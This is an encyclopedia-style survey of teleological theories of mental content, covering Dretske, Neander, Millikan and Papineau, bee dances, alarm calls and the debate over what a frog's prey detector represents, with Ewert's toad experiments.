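If a red bottle top later triggers C, C misrepresents it as a red spot. C is also a belief, or at least what Dretske called a proto-belief, because it has the function of carrying certain information and uses that information to guide the bird. He took the idea that a belief is a map by which we steer from Frank Ramsey. He explained desire similarly, with the bird's desire for food being its tendency to form such a connection when the movement brings food.

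### Why the moth has no beliefs

Some moths dodge when they hear the high-pitched pulses that bats use to find prey. Dretske accepted that the neurons that register the sound represent bats, since their function is to indicate bats. But he denied that the moth believes a bat is near. These neurons make the moth dodge because its genes wired them that way, not because of what they indicate about its surroundings. A moth that hatched on an island without bats would presumably dodge too if someone played it the right sound.

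There are moths with this wiring because the same neurons indicated bats to their ancestors, which passed on the genes for it. But Dretske thought that the content of a state explains an animal's behaviour only when the animal's own experience has changed its wiring, as the bird's experience of red spots and food did.

This conclusion is easy to accept for moths, and perhaps for froglets that snap accurately at their first prey. It is harder to accept for people, because some psychologists think we are born with certain basic concepts. If they are right, Dretske can say those concepts have content, but he has to deny that their content explains what an infant does with them until learning has recruited them for some use. Other philosophers go further than Dretske and doubt that automatic responses like the moth's involve representation at all. They often require that a representation be separable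 from the particular stimulus that produces it. Ganson argues in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* that this requirement is a mistake.

### From pecking to human action

Lockery and Stich asked whether brains contain anything like Dretske's C's and M's, and concluded that his picture fitted the neuroscience of the time quite well. Researchers had recorded neurons whose activity varied with features of a stimulus, and had produced twitches and blinks by stimulating particular regions of the brain and spinal cord. In 1989, though, little was known about how rewards connect C's to M's. Lockery and Stich also thought Dretske's notion of representation was useful for studying animals but a poor model of human thought.

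Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives one reason why it might be. Suppose I come to believe that you have insulted me. If I am timid, I may do nothing. If I am quick-tempered, I may insult you back or hit you, and next week the same belief may lead me to do something else. There is no movement M that such a belief always causes. Dretske could say that learning recruits a belief for a flexible role, in which its effects depend on my other beliefs and desires. But then rewarding a bird for pecking is no longer a good model of how a belief gets its content. A reward strengthens whatever connection preceded it, and Ludwig doubts that this could produce a role that depends on what each belief is about.

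Ludwig's other main objection is that C acquires its function only once it has come to cause M, so having this function can't be what made it cause M. C came to cause M because of what it had indicated earlier, before it represented anything. A defender might say that when we mention a belief's content, we refer indirectly to this earlier indicating. Ludwig answers that we might as well mention the earlier indicating directly. This seems a serious problem for Dretske's claim that content explains behaviour, but less of one for his account of what content is. C could still represent red spots because of how it was recruited, even if its representing them didn't help explain why it causes M.

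### Can anything have the function of indicating?

Dretske kept his strict definition of indication, which requires a probability of 1, but he allowed the connection to be local. If people are the only ones who ring doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ring there indicates that someone is at the door. It would no longer indicate this if manufacturers started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them.

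Even a local connection must have no exceptions while it lasts. So for learning to recruit C because it indicates red spots, C must never occur without a red spot during the bird's training. Fodor doubted that animals would meet this condition often enough, given that the same states misfire later. Dretske could say that C indicates red spots under certain background conditions, but he would have to specify them without adding conditions ad hoc or mentioning anything mental, such as the bird's not being distracted.

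Ruth Millikan's more fundamental objection, in *Troubles with Wagner's Reading of Millikan*, is that nothing could have indicating, in Dretske's sense, as its function. A selected-effects function is something that a thing does, and a correlation isn't something that any single state or organ does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument with human colour vision. Suppose that everyone's visual system goes into a certain state, RED, when something red is in view. For RED to indicate red things, other people's visual systems must go into RED only in the presence of red, and mine can do nothing to ensure that. A looser correlation would not help, because my visual system can't ensure that either. Millikan agrees that a properly working visual system produces states that carry information, but she regards this as a side effect, like the thumping of a heart.

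Some philosophers put the point more simply by saying that functions are effects, while what a perceptual state indicates is usually one of its causes. A heart can move blood, but the bird's internal state can't cause the red spot it indicates. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, although he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory. Shea (2007) accepts that functions concern only effects and adds information to the theory as a separate requirement. Karen Neander instead denied that functions concern only effects.

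### Neander's response functions

In Neander's usage, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. The pancreas, for example, releases insulin when blood sugar rises. Releasing insulin is an effect, but it would be dangerous if it happened at random. Selection favoured pancreases that released insulin *in response to* a rise in blood sugar, so a full description of the organ's function has to include what is supposed to trigger the release. Neander calls this a response function. A visual system can likewise have the function of going into RED in response to something red, because selection can favour a disposition for red things to cause that state. The system doesn't have to make sure that there are red things, or control anyone else's eyes.

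In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander made response functions the basis of a theory of sensory representation, which she called informational teleosemantics. Its central claim is roughly that

a sensory state R represents C if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to C.

Content therefore depends on the mechanism that makes a representation (its producer), not the mechanism that uses it (its consumer). The theory doesn't require RED to have ever been a perfect sign of red, since a disposition can be worth having even if it often goes wrong. The theory also has a simple account of error. If a contrast illusion makes a grey patch look red, the visual system has gone into RED in response to something that isn't red, so RED misrepresents the patch.

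A system can't have been selected for a sensitivity it never had, so Neander holds that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving rather than food. But this doesn't settle the problem of distance, because a visual system responds to a red surface only by responding to the light that comes from it, and selection must have favoured both responses. Neander's solution is that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the surface, and not the other way round. When several candidates are linked in this way, the state represents the most distant one.

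Neander's theory is about sensory systems in animals, but it might also apply to Dretske's bacteria. A lack of oxygen doesn't turn a magnet, so the bacteria's magnets were never selected for responding to it. They were presumably selected for responding to the Earth's magnetic field, by means of the field immediately around them. If so, the bar magnet causes a mistake about the direction of magnetic north rather than about oxygen.

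### What Neander adds, and what remains

We can apparently perceive things, such as an unfamiliar shade, that played no part in the evolution of our senses. To allow for this, Neander added that some systems have the function of producing states whose relations to one another mirror the relations among the things that cause them. A new state can then get its content from its place among the other states.

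Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, object that a state's place in the order may not be enough to determine what it represents. They imagine a system with five states that represent acceleration. Selection has given the first state the content 0 m/s², the second 0–1 m/s² and the fifth anything above 5 m/s², but the third and fourth never occurred while the system was evolving. The third might represent 1–3 m/s² and the fourth 3–5 m/s², or the dividing line might be at 2 or 4. Neander allows such systems to distort distances, as a map may stretch one region and shrink another, so the order of the states doesn't determine where the line falls.

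Mendelovici and Bourget also question Neander's main argument for the theory, which is that the sciences of mind and brain already attribute to parts of the brain the function of processing information. Even if those sciences are right, they say, it doesn't follow that such functions are enough to make a state about something, or that nothing else could be. Neander starts with familiar experiences, such as tasting coffee or remembering a white beach, but most of her evidence concerns unconscious processing, such as a toad's visual system picking out prey. Mendelovici and Bourget want more reason to think that an account of unconscious processing also explains those experiences. For example, a conscious experience of red arguably represents a simple quality that no surface has, while Neander's theory implies that it represents the way a surface reflects light.

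Neander intended her theory to apply only to sensory and perceptual states. Millikan has pointed out that tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about tomorrow, so no mechanism can have the function of producing that thought in response to it. Neander therefore needs a further account of how other thoughts get their content from simpler ones. In Millikan's own theory, a thought's content depends on the conditions under which using the thought succeeds, so the thought's object doesn't have to cause it.

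## Content fixed by use: Millikan and Papineau

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees at a leopard call, look up at an eagle call and look down at a snake call. Papineau uses these calls to introduce an idea that he and Ruth Millikan both published in 1984, that a sign's meaning depends on what the response to it is good for and not on what triggers the sign. The monkey that calls is the sign's producer, and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. Looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is coming and wastes its time otherwise. So the eagle call means that an eagle is coming, even if monkeys also make it when they see fast-moving clouds or low-flying aeroplanes.

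The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. When a monkey sees an eagle, its visual system presumably goes into some state, which its motor system uses to control its movements. On Papineau's view, the state represents an eagle for the same reason the call does. This also lets him stop the regress in which every thought needs another thought to interpret it. A consumer interprets a sign by acting in a way that suits a certain condition, so it doesn't need a further thought about what the sign means.

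### Proper functions and Normal conditions

Millikan calls selected-effects functions "proper functions", and her definition covers more than Neander's because it doesn't mention genes. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version in two parts. An item A has the proper function F if either

1. A is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features A has copied from them, and A exists because they did F; or
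2. a device that has F as a proper function produced A, and such devices normally achieve F by producing things like A.

Hearts fall under the first part of the definition, and so do words, since people keep using a word because of the effects it has had on hearers. Things that fall under the second part have what Millikan calls derived proper functions. Several philosophers had objected to definitions of this sort because William Harvey knew the heart's function long before anyone knew about natural selection. Millikan replies that she isn't analysing what people have in mind when they talk about functions, just as a chemist who says that water is H₂O isn't describing what people have in mind when they ask for a glass of it.

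A thing can also perform its function by luck. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, imagines finding a bright green chameleon on a brown log and moving it to matching grass out of pity. The chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has then helped it avoid predators, but only because it failed to match the log. To exclude such cases, Millikan uses what she calls a Normal explanation. This is the least detailed explanation of how things of a certain type have historically performed their function, in a way that is as uniform as possible across the cases. Normal conditions are those the explanation has to include. For a heart, Kingsbury says, the explanation includes its structure, the circuit of blood vessels and the electrical impulses that make it beat, but not where those impulses come from. "Normal" doesn't mean "usual", because the explanation covers only the occasions on which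 the function was performed.

With these terms we can state the theory for signs that describe how things are. Roughly,

R represents C if C is a Normal condition, specific to R, for R's consumer to perform its function.

The words "specific to R" keep background conditions such as gravity out of a representation's content. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger nearby, so the splash means danger. But diving could only help if there was gravity too, and nobody thinks the splash is about gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters reply on Millikan's behalf that gravity is there whether or not a beaver splashes, so it isn't specific to the splash.

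The theory also differs from Neander's on Dretske's bacteria. As the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain, the magnets represent the way out of oxygen-rich water, because they help the bacteria by leading them that way.

### The bee dance

A splash at a particular time and place means danger at that time and place. Millikan calls this kind of correspondence between signs and conditions a mapping rule, and her favourite example is the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggling run, and the bees that watch it fly off to look for the nectar. The angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the directions of the nectar and the sun. If the bee turns its dance 10 degrees further from the vertical, the watching bees fly 10 degrees further from the sun. Their ancestors found nectar when it lay in the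 direction they flew, so the rule is that a dance at angle θ to the vertical means nectar at angle θ to the sun.

*Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea 2013) considers a case in which, by chance, no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees. The first such dance isn't a copy of earlier ones, so it has no function under the first part of Millikan's definition. But selection favoured a mechanism that matches the angle of the dance to the direction of the nectar, whatever that direction is. When the nectar is at 84 degrees, the mechanism's function is to send bees that way by producing an 84-degree dance, and the dance inherits the function of sending them there. Similarly, when a chameleon sits on a surface unlike any that chameleons have sat on before, its new skin pattern has the derived function of hiding the chameleon.

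Millikan describes the match between dances and directions as an isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, and sometimes treats it as the basic relation of representing, with functions needed only to explain error. Godfrey-Smith objected that isomorphisms are too easy to find. Any two sets with the same number of members can be paired off one to one, usually in a great many ways. Shea makes the point with two invented rules for distance. (Real bees waggle for longer when the nectar is further away.)

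| Number of waggles | Orderly rule | Scrambled rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Under the orderly rule, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled rule has no such formula, but mathematically it is equally an isomorphism. If bees had evolved to fly 60 metres after seeing three waggles, and the dances had matched the nectar often enough to make this worthwhile, three waggles would have meant 60 metres. So the way bees use the dances picks out one mapping from all the others, and the mere existence of a mapping doesn't explain why a dance means what it does. Shea concludes that Godfrey-Smith's objection doesn't undermine Millikan's theory, because the theory never needed isomorphism as a separate requirement.

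The orderly rule does have the advantage of extending to new signs. If a single mechanism turns the number of waggles into a distance, six waggles mean nectar at 50 metres. The scrambled rule is just a list with no entry for six waggles. So the theory can give content to a new sign only if the system works in a general way that covers it.

Millikan thinks that beliefs work like this too. Kingsbury's example is the belief that there is play-dough stuck to a computer mouse, which perhaps nobody had held before. Replacing one of its concepts with another gives a different belief, about a correspondingly different situation. But the analogy with bees is loose. Each feature of a bee's dance expresses a complete claim, since three waggles mean that there is nectar 100 metres away whatever the angle of the dance. The concept of play-dough doesn't express a claim until a thinker combines it with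 other concepts, and Shea notes that it is less clear how functions of this kind apply to such parts. Bee dances are a convincing example of how a new state can have content, but we have little more than a sketch of how new beliefs do.

### Signs that describe and direct at once

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that simple danger signals, such as a beaver's splash, mean both "danger here" and "dive!". She starts with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which someone could use either as a shopping list or as an inventory. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag, but if an inventory doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. A shopping list is directive, because its function is to get people to bring about what it represents. An inventory is descriptive, because it is useful only if things are already as it represents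 them.

Millikan named signs that both describe and direct after the pushmi-pullyu, the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, it calls its chicks, and they come to eat. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come. It can do this only if there is food, so it also represents that there is food. Millikan thinks that this is simpler than having a belief and a desire. To use a belief about where food is, an animal must combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do, whereas a chick just goes to the hen.

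Millikan also counts the bee dance as a pushmi-pullyu sign, though it is a less clear case. There is evidence that bees watching a dance mark the nectar's location on an internal map of their surroundings, and that they ignore a dance that would put it in the middle of a lake they know. She says the dance still qualifies if bees only ever use the mark to fly to the nectar. But ignoring a dance because of a remembered lake looks a little like combining information, which such signs were not supposed to require.

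Millikan's human examples include intentions. If I intend to be in London tomorrow, the same state gets me onto the train and lets me plan the rest of the week around being there. Similarly, a parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing how people eat and telling the child to eat that way.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the core of Millikan's theory makes every representation pushmi-pullyu, including beliefs. One possible reason is that the consumer of any representation has something to do in response, which may be enough to give the representation directive content. If Artiga is right, calling a representation pushmi-pullyu no longer distinguishes a hen's call from a belief. Ward (2026) suggests a stricter test for directive representation, on which a state must help bring about an outcome in a way that isn't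 tied to any particular behaviour. A splash that only ever makes beavers dive would presumably fail it.

### Being wrong most of the time

A sign can be false nearly every time it occurs, just as nearly all sperm fail to do what they are for. Papineau supposes that vervets give the eagle call on the slightest pretext, so that the vast majority of these calls are false alarms. Responding could still benefit the monkeys, because a false alarm wastes only a glance, while a missed eagle may kill. If missing an eagle is 1,000 times as bad for a monkey as taking a glance, and looking up always saves the monkey, then it should look up whenever the chance of an eagle is better than one in 1,000. So 99 calls in every 100 could be false and the monkeys would still do well to respond. Only the few true alarms help to explain why vervets respond to the call, because looking up benefits them only when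 there is an eagle, and so the call means an eagle.

Frequent false alarms are harder to accommodate on indicator theories. Even Dretske's later theory rules out false alarms while learning recruits the state. Millikan requires only that the sign and the condition occurred together often enough in the past to make the response worthwhile. Usher's comparative theory can accommodate frequent false alarms, but it implies that the call represents clouds if clouds set it off more reliably than eagles do.

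Mimics are also less of a problem for Millikan's theory. Female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract males, and female *Photuris versicolor* fireflies imitate the flash and eat the males that come. Flying towards a *Photuris* female never helped a *Photinus* male to reproduce, so the male's internal state represents a mate, and it misrepresents a predator as a mate when the flash is an imitation.

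### Papineau on desires and beliefs

Papineau's account of human thought starts with desires, and it holds that a desire's content is the result that the desire has the specific function of bringing about. This result must be more specific than survival and reproduction, so Papineau draws on how biologists divide a body into parts. Every organ ultimately contributes to survival, but each also has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level of analysis where it appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it can fulfil that function even when faulty lungs leave the blood with too little oxygen. Similarly, a desire for water has the specific function of getting water into the body, and it has fulfilled that function even if a faulty stomach means that the water does no good.

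Beliefs get their content from the desires they serve. If a consumer with the end E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then

R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E.

Suppose a thirsty monkey heads for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey happens to find a pool on the way. Its desire is satisfied although its belief is false, which might suggest that truth isn't what makes beliefs useful. Papineau replies that the monkey was just lucky. The belief's function is to fit the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream, and it didn't do that.

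The word "ensures" is too strong, though. Kingsbury points out that someone tied to a railway track may have only true beliefs about the situation and still not get away. Millikan's version avoids this problem because a Normal condition doesn't have to guarantee success. If I want coffee and believe there is some in my mug, the fact that coffee is there is part of the Normal explanation of how the belief gets me what I want, even if I then knock the mug over.

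A harder problem is to say which of a desire's effects gives it its content. A desire for something sweet made our ancestors eat sweet things, which gave them sugar, which gave them energy, which helped them have children. All of these seem to be functions of the desire, yet a sugar-free sweet satisfies it. Kingsbury answers for Millikan that we should look at the mechanisms that use the desire as a representation. These are the mechanisms for reasoning and action, not digestion, and they combine the desire with beliefs about what is sweet and where to find it. Fodor suspected that answers like this work only because we already know what the desire is for. Kingsbury replies that this affects how we find out what a desire's function is, but not what makes it the function. That seems right, but Kingsbury's answer about mechanisms also refers to what certain beliefs are about, and beliefs were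 supposed to get their content from the desires they serve. Presumably the same history has to fix both at once, and nobody has worked out in detail how.

Some beliefs may also be useful whether or not they are true. People who slightly overrate their abilities tend to be happier and to cope better with stress, and this may have helped their ancestors too. Kingsbury replies that the content of such a belief comes from its place in the whole system of beliefs, and that the rule for the whole system comes from cases where truth mattered. Millikan's theory would face a problem only if some mechanism produced false beliefs *because* they were false, without relying on other mechanisms that produce true ones. This reply is plausible if useful falsehoods are exceptions, but Plantinga argues that naturalists can't assume that they are.

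### Does it matter how a sign is produced?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan held in 1989 that how a representation is produced is irrelevant to its content. Shea objected in *Consumers need information* (2007), developing a brief suggestion of Godfrey-Smith's. We ordinarily explain success by truth. For example, John got a beer because he believed, correctly, that there was one in the fridge. But if John's belief represents, by definition, whatever condition makes the actions it causes succeed, then saying that he succeeded because his belief was true is close to saying that he succeeded because the conditions for success were met. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, compares this to the doctor in Molière who says a drug makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to make people sleep.

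Shea's solution was to add a condition about input. A state R must also carry information about C, which it does if

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur)

for some common natural reason within a certain region and period. The fact that R carried this information must also help to explain why the system evolved. This definition of information doesn't mention success, so when we say that a belief was true we are no longer merely saying that the conditions for success were met.

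Artiga doubts that the extra condition helps. The flash that attracts a male firefly raises the chance that a mate is there, but also the chance that a predator is. A false signal carries just as much of this information as a true one of the same type, so it is hard to see how the information could explain why one male succeeded and another didn't. The condition also causes trouble for new signs. Suppose a bee performs a certain dance for the first time in history and there is no nectar where it sends the others. The dance seems to have a false content, but it has never gone together with nectar in that place. Shea might reply that his definition concerns chances, so a new dance could still raise the chance that nectar is there. Even so, that dance can't have helped to explain how the system evolved. Shea has since developed a different theory, which supplements functions with what Sánchez,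 in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, calls exploitable relations.

Artiga also argues that the explanation was never circular. On Millikan's theory, content depends on *past* successes, so it can explain a present success without already including it. Shea had anticipated this reply and thought that appealing to past successes didn't make the explanation any more substantial. But the example of bees suggests that it can be quite substantial. A bee finds nectar because the angle of the dance determines which way it flies and there is nectar in that direction. This explains how the bee succeeded, whereas the doctor's remark about the drug doesn't explain how the drug works.

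Millikan replied to Shea in the same issue of the journal, arguing that we can explain success by truth without mentioning natural information at all. She agreed that simple systems depend on some kind of information to produce their signs, but not the kind Shea had defined. She rejects the common reading of her theory, on which consumers alone determine content, and in 2017 she argued that representations always carry natural information about their contents when their producers work Normally. Her view is therefore closer to Shea's than the exchange suggests. Both can accept that if eagle calls had nothing to do with eagles, looking up on hearing them would have been no better than looking up at random, and selection would not have favoured it. They disagree about whether the link between calls and eagles is part of what gives the call its content, or only helps explain how monkeys came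 to have a call worth responding to.

Other philosophers think that Millikan's requirements on producers are already too strong. Her theory requires producers and consumers to have evolved to cooperate, but Stegmann (2009) argues in *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* that many animal signals don't meet this requirement. Stegmann proposes instead that the consumer alone makes something a signal and determines what it means.

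## Which content does a detector have? The dispute over the frog

Neander's theory implies that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, while Millikan's implies that it represents food. Two other candidates are a fly and the pattern of light on the frog's retina. All four are present when a frog in a pond spots an ordinary fly, but in less ordinary cases the candidates differ on whether the frog's state is accurate.

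| What sets off the firing | If it means "fly" | If it means "frog food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" | If it means "retinal pattern" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | True | True | True | True |
| A small edible beetle | False | True | True | True |
| A poisonous fly | True | False | True | True |
| A drifting pellet | False | False | True | True |
| An image projected onto the retina | False | False | False | True |

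### Fodor's argument

Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't determine which of these candidates is the detector's content. Suppose that every small dark thing that moved past the frog's ancestors was a fly. Then a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small dark moving things would have snapped on the same occasions, so they would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring. Selection depends on how many flies a frog eats, however we describe the flies. The same argument applies to "fly or pellet" if the frog's ancestors never encountered pellets.

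The argument doesn't need a perfect overlap. The hypothetical cell described earlier also fired at pellets, and sometimes at nothing. Assuming the frog never misses, if the firing means *fly*, it is true 82% of the time and every true firing brings a meal. If it means *small, dark, moving thing*, it is true 91% of the time, but only nine in ten true firings bring a meal. Either way the frog gets 0.82 flies per firing, which is what matters for selection. Manolo Martínez has described the choice between the candidate contents as one between how often the state is true and how much the animal gains when it is true.

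The usual reply is that selection *for* a property depends on which property causes the selection. Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy in which balls fall through layers of progressively smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because painting them red would not have stopped them falling through.

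We can ask similar questions about the frog's past. If flies had contained no nourishment, snapping at them would not have helped the frogs. If the pond had been full of equally nourishing beetles that looked and moved like flies, snapping would have worked just as well. So being a fly mattered only because flies were food. Pellets would not have fed the frogs, so "or pellet" does not help explain their success. This is roughly Millikan's answer to Fodor, and Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, finds it convincing. It requires the content to help explain why earlier frogs succeeded, which is a much stricter requirement than fitting the occasions on which they did.

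But the frog's ancestors would have starved if flies had been large and pale, or had sat still. Flies' small size, dark color and movement all helped the frog get fed, as did the pattern they cast on the retina, whereas the green of Sober's balls did nothing to get the balls to the bottom. We can therefore use counterfactuals about the past to exclude properties that were merely present when frogs succeeded, but not to choose between properties that each contributed to the success.

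They also have trouble ruling out artificial contents. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, considers the content *an insect before time t or a pellet after t*, and imagines a researcher who, after t, feeds any frog that swallows a pellet. Every past success fits this content, and so, in an odd way, would future ones. Bergman would exclude it by distinguishing natural similarities from contrived ones. That leaves the distinction unexplained, but many parts of philosophy need it too, so it seems unfair to demand that a theory of content explain it.

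Martínez raised a less contrived case, a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. If it sets off the cell, we may want to say that the firing represents where the speck is. But many rules connecting firings to positions assign the same positions to every speck that frogs have caught and different positions to this one. Asking which rule would have explained the frog's success doesn't help, because no frog could succeed.

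### Three problems in one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that several distinct problems share the name "functional indeterminacy". Bergman's idealised account of how a frog gets fed helps to separate them:

1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision.
2. It casts an image on the retina.
3. The nervous system responds with a state, X, that varies with the speck's position and speed.
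4. X makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue.
5. The tongue meets the speck.
6. The frog swallows it.
7. The speck turns out to be an insect.
8. The frog digests the insect, and is more likely to survive and breed.

The speck and the image it causes on the retina are different things, and choosing between them as the content is the problem of distance, which also arose for indicator theories. The speck and the insect, however, are the same thing. Choosing between these contents is hard because being a moving speck and being an insect nearly always went together in the frog's past, although a pellet has only the first property. The function of the tongue mechanism is also hard to specify. With one movement it catches a speck, catches an insect, feeds the frog and helps the frog to breed, and each of these seems to be a correct description of its function.

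Solving one problem may not solve the others. Even if we showed that X represents objects and not images, we would still not know whether it represents them as specks or as insects. One way to solve the problem about describing functions is to show that each trait has only one correct description of its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Carolyn Price has proposed principles for finding that description. Berent Enç agreed that teleological theories need determinate functions but raised problems for Price's attempt to supply them.

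Neander noticed that the frog tracks small moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. She called theories that choose an earlier content in this series "low church" and theories that choose a later one "high church".

### The case for food, and how much food includes

Millikan argues that the detector represents food because of how the consumer, here the mechanism that controls the tongue, uses its signal. Snapping at a small dark moving thing benefits the frog only if the thing is food.

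But the consumer needs more than food to repeat its ancestors' success. Neander raised this objection using the example of male hoverflies, which chase females. A chase led to descendants only if the female was fertile, she lived long enough to lay eggs, and the eggs hatched into fertile offspring. If all these conditions are part of the content, a male misrepresents a female whenever it chases one that is infertile or that a bat is about to eat. Likewise, the frog's state might have to mean something like *nourishing, harmless food that won't lead me into the path of a heron*.

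Millikan answered that a state can represent only what its producer can detect. Martínez objects that, in the relevant sense of "detect", producers can generally detect these very specific conditions too. The frog detects food only by responding to a cue that usually occurs with food, and the same cue usually occurs with harmless food.

Papineau stops the content from growing by appealing to the consumer's specific function, which leaves out the work of other organs. The specific function of the frog's consumer is to catch flying insects, so the state represents a flying insect. This deals well with later misfortunes, such as the bat or the heron, but less well with poison. Bergman points out that the frog has no other system for making sure its catch isn't poisonous, so it's unclear why the consumer's function is to catch flying insects and not *non-poisonous* flying insects.

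Paul Pietroski objects that high contents can have nothing to do with what an animal notices. He imagined creatures called kimu, which have a brain state that drives them up a hill to look at red sunsets. Climbing the hill happens to keep them away from their predators, and selection favours the brain state for that reason. On a theory like Millikan's, the state represents the absence of predators, although only the red of the sky sets it off. Anyone who accepts this conclusion will find it hard to say that the content describes how things seem to the kimu.

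In *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024), Millikan complains that philosophers have made a determinate answer about the frog's optic nerve into a test of teleosemantics, and that the outsize literature on it has passed on a distorted picture of the theory. She had already objected to a common argument for indeterminacy, which holds that because most specks near a pond are flies, a state that represents specks would explain the frog's success as well as one that represents flies. Millikan replies that this explanation is statistical, and that content depends on the causal explanation of success. The frog was fed on a given day because it caught a fly, and the proportion of flies among specks had no effect on that meal.

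This is a fair point about the statistics, but the causal explanation of a meal also includes the fact that the speck was where the tongue went, as Bergman's list shows. So Millikan's distinction is a reason to keep the fly in the explanation, but it isn't obviously a reason to leave the speck out of the content.

### Ewert's toads

Neander argued that the frog's detector represents visible features, such as size and movement, rather than food. She drew on research on toads, which recognise prey in much the same way as frogs. From the early 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues studied which moving objects make a toad hunt and which make it flee. They put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved dark cardboard shapes around it and counted how many times a minute it turned to face them, which is the first step in a sequence that ends with a snap.

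A small square made the toads turn fairly often. When the experimenters lengthened it in the direction of its movement, like a crawling worm, the toads turned more often. When they lengthened it across the direction of movement, like a worm standing on end, the toads soon lost interest. The two strips could be the same shape and size and differ only in their direction of travel. Large squares made the toads crouch or back away.

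The group then recorded from cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. One type, called T5.2, showed a similar pattern, firing most at a strip moving lengthwise, less at a square and least at a strip moving crosswise. When the experimenters damaged a neighbouring area that normally inhibits the tectum, T5.2 cells lost much of their selectivity, and the toads began to hunt crosswise strips and large squares too.

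These results show that "small, dark and moving" is too crude a description of what toads respond to. T5.2 cells are sensitive to a relation between an object's shape and its direction of motion, whether the object is a worm or a piece of cardboard. Neander concluded that the cells represent something worm-like in motion. A healthy toad that hunts a cardboard strip has therefore represented it correctly. The theory still allows for error, because a toad with the brain damage described above goes into the same state in response to things that aren't worm-like.

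Neander thought that a toad's visual system misrepresents only when it malfunctions. If a healthy toad snaps at cardboard, its visual system is working just as it evolved to work, so it seems odd to call this an error. Healthy people often make mistakes, but Neander attributed these to learning and inference, in which a sound method can lead to a false conclusion. Millikan objects that this confuses malfunction with failure due to circumstances. A healthy toad's visual state might fail without malfunctioning, just as most sperm fail to fertilize an egg without being defective.

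There is also some evidence about the bottom rung. doc.surf's *vision in toads* explains that toads judge an object's real size by taking its distance into account. A small object nearby and a large one further away can cast images of the same size, yet a toad may hunt the first and not the second. So its hunting behaviour can't be tracking a fixed size of retinal image. Peter Schulte has used such perceptual constancies to argue that perception represents distant things. It seems much more natural to say that a toad's state represents an object's size than that it represents a long list of images, each paired with a cue to distance, though the second reading remains possible. But the finding is about the whole animal and doesn't show that each cell in the chain corrects for distance.

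### Can the science decide?

Neander also argued that neuroscientists explain prey-catching by what the cells respond to, and that a theory of content should agree with the best science. *How Frogs See the World* also proposes testing theories by whether the contents they assign fit our best explanations of animal behaviour, instead of by intuition. This would be an advance, since intuitions about frogs differ so much.

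*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) argues that the test doesn't work, partly because scientists describe the same cells in different ways. Of three papers on a moth's hearing, one describes the relevant signals in terms of bat calls, another in terms of the risk of being eaten by a bat, and the third in terms of ultrasound. These are roughly the rungs of Neander's ladder. Ewert himself described the firing of T5.2 cells as prey recognition, a higher rung than the one Neander took his work to support.

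The other difficulty is that the argument is circular. The experiments show that T5.2 cells are causally sensitive to worm-like motion and not to prey as such. To conclude that the cells represent worm-like motion, we also have to assume that a state can represent only what it is causally sensitive to. That assumption comes from Neander's theory, not from the experiments. The objection seems right, because Ewert's cardboard strips would have produced the same results if selection had built a prey detector that used worm-like motion as its cue.

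The experiments still show which disposition a toad has, because they separate properties that normally occur together in nature. We would need other evidence to find out why selection favoured that disposition. Suppose some ancestral toads had also hunted crosswise strips, and had left fewer offspring because they approached snakes. Then selection would have favoured ignoring such shapes, regardless of how we describe it. But if no ancestral toad could tell a worm from a worm-like strip, there was no selection for that ability. It may well be true that a toad with the ability would have done better, but this is not enough to show that selection actually favoured it.

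### Accepting more than one content

Some philosophers still look for a single answer to what the frog's detector represents. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that earlier solutions fail and proposes an "explanation-based" teleosemantics. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, uses another version, causal-behavioural teleosemantics, to argue that the detector represents prey.

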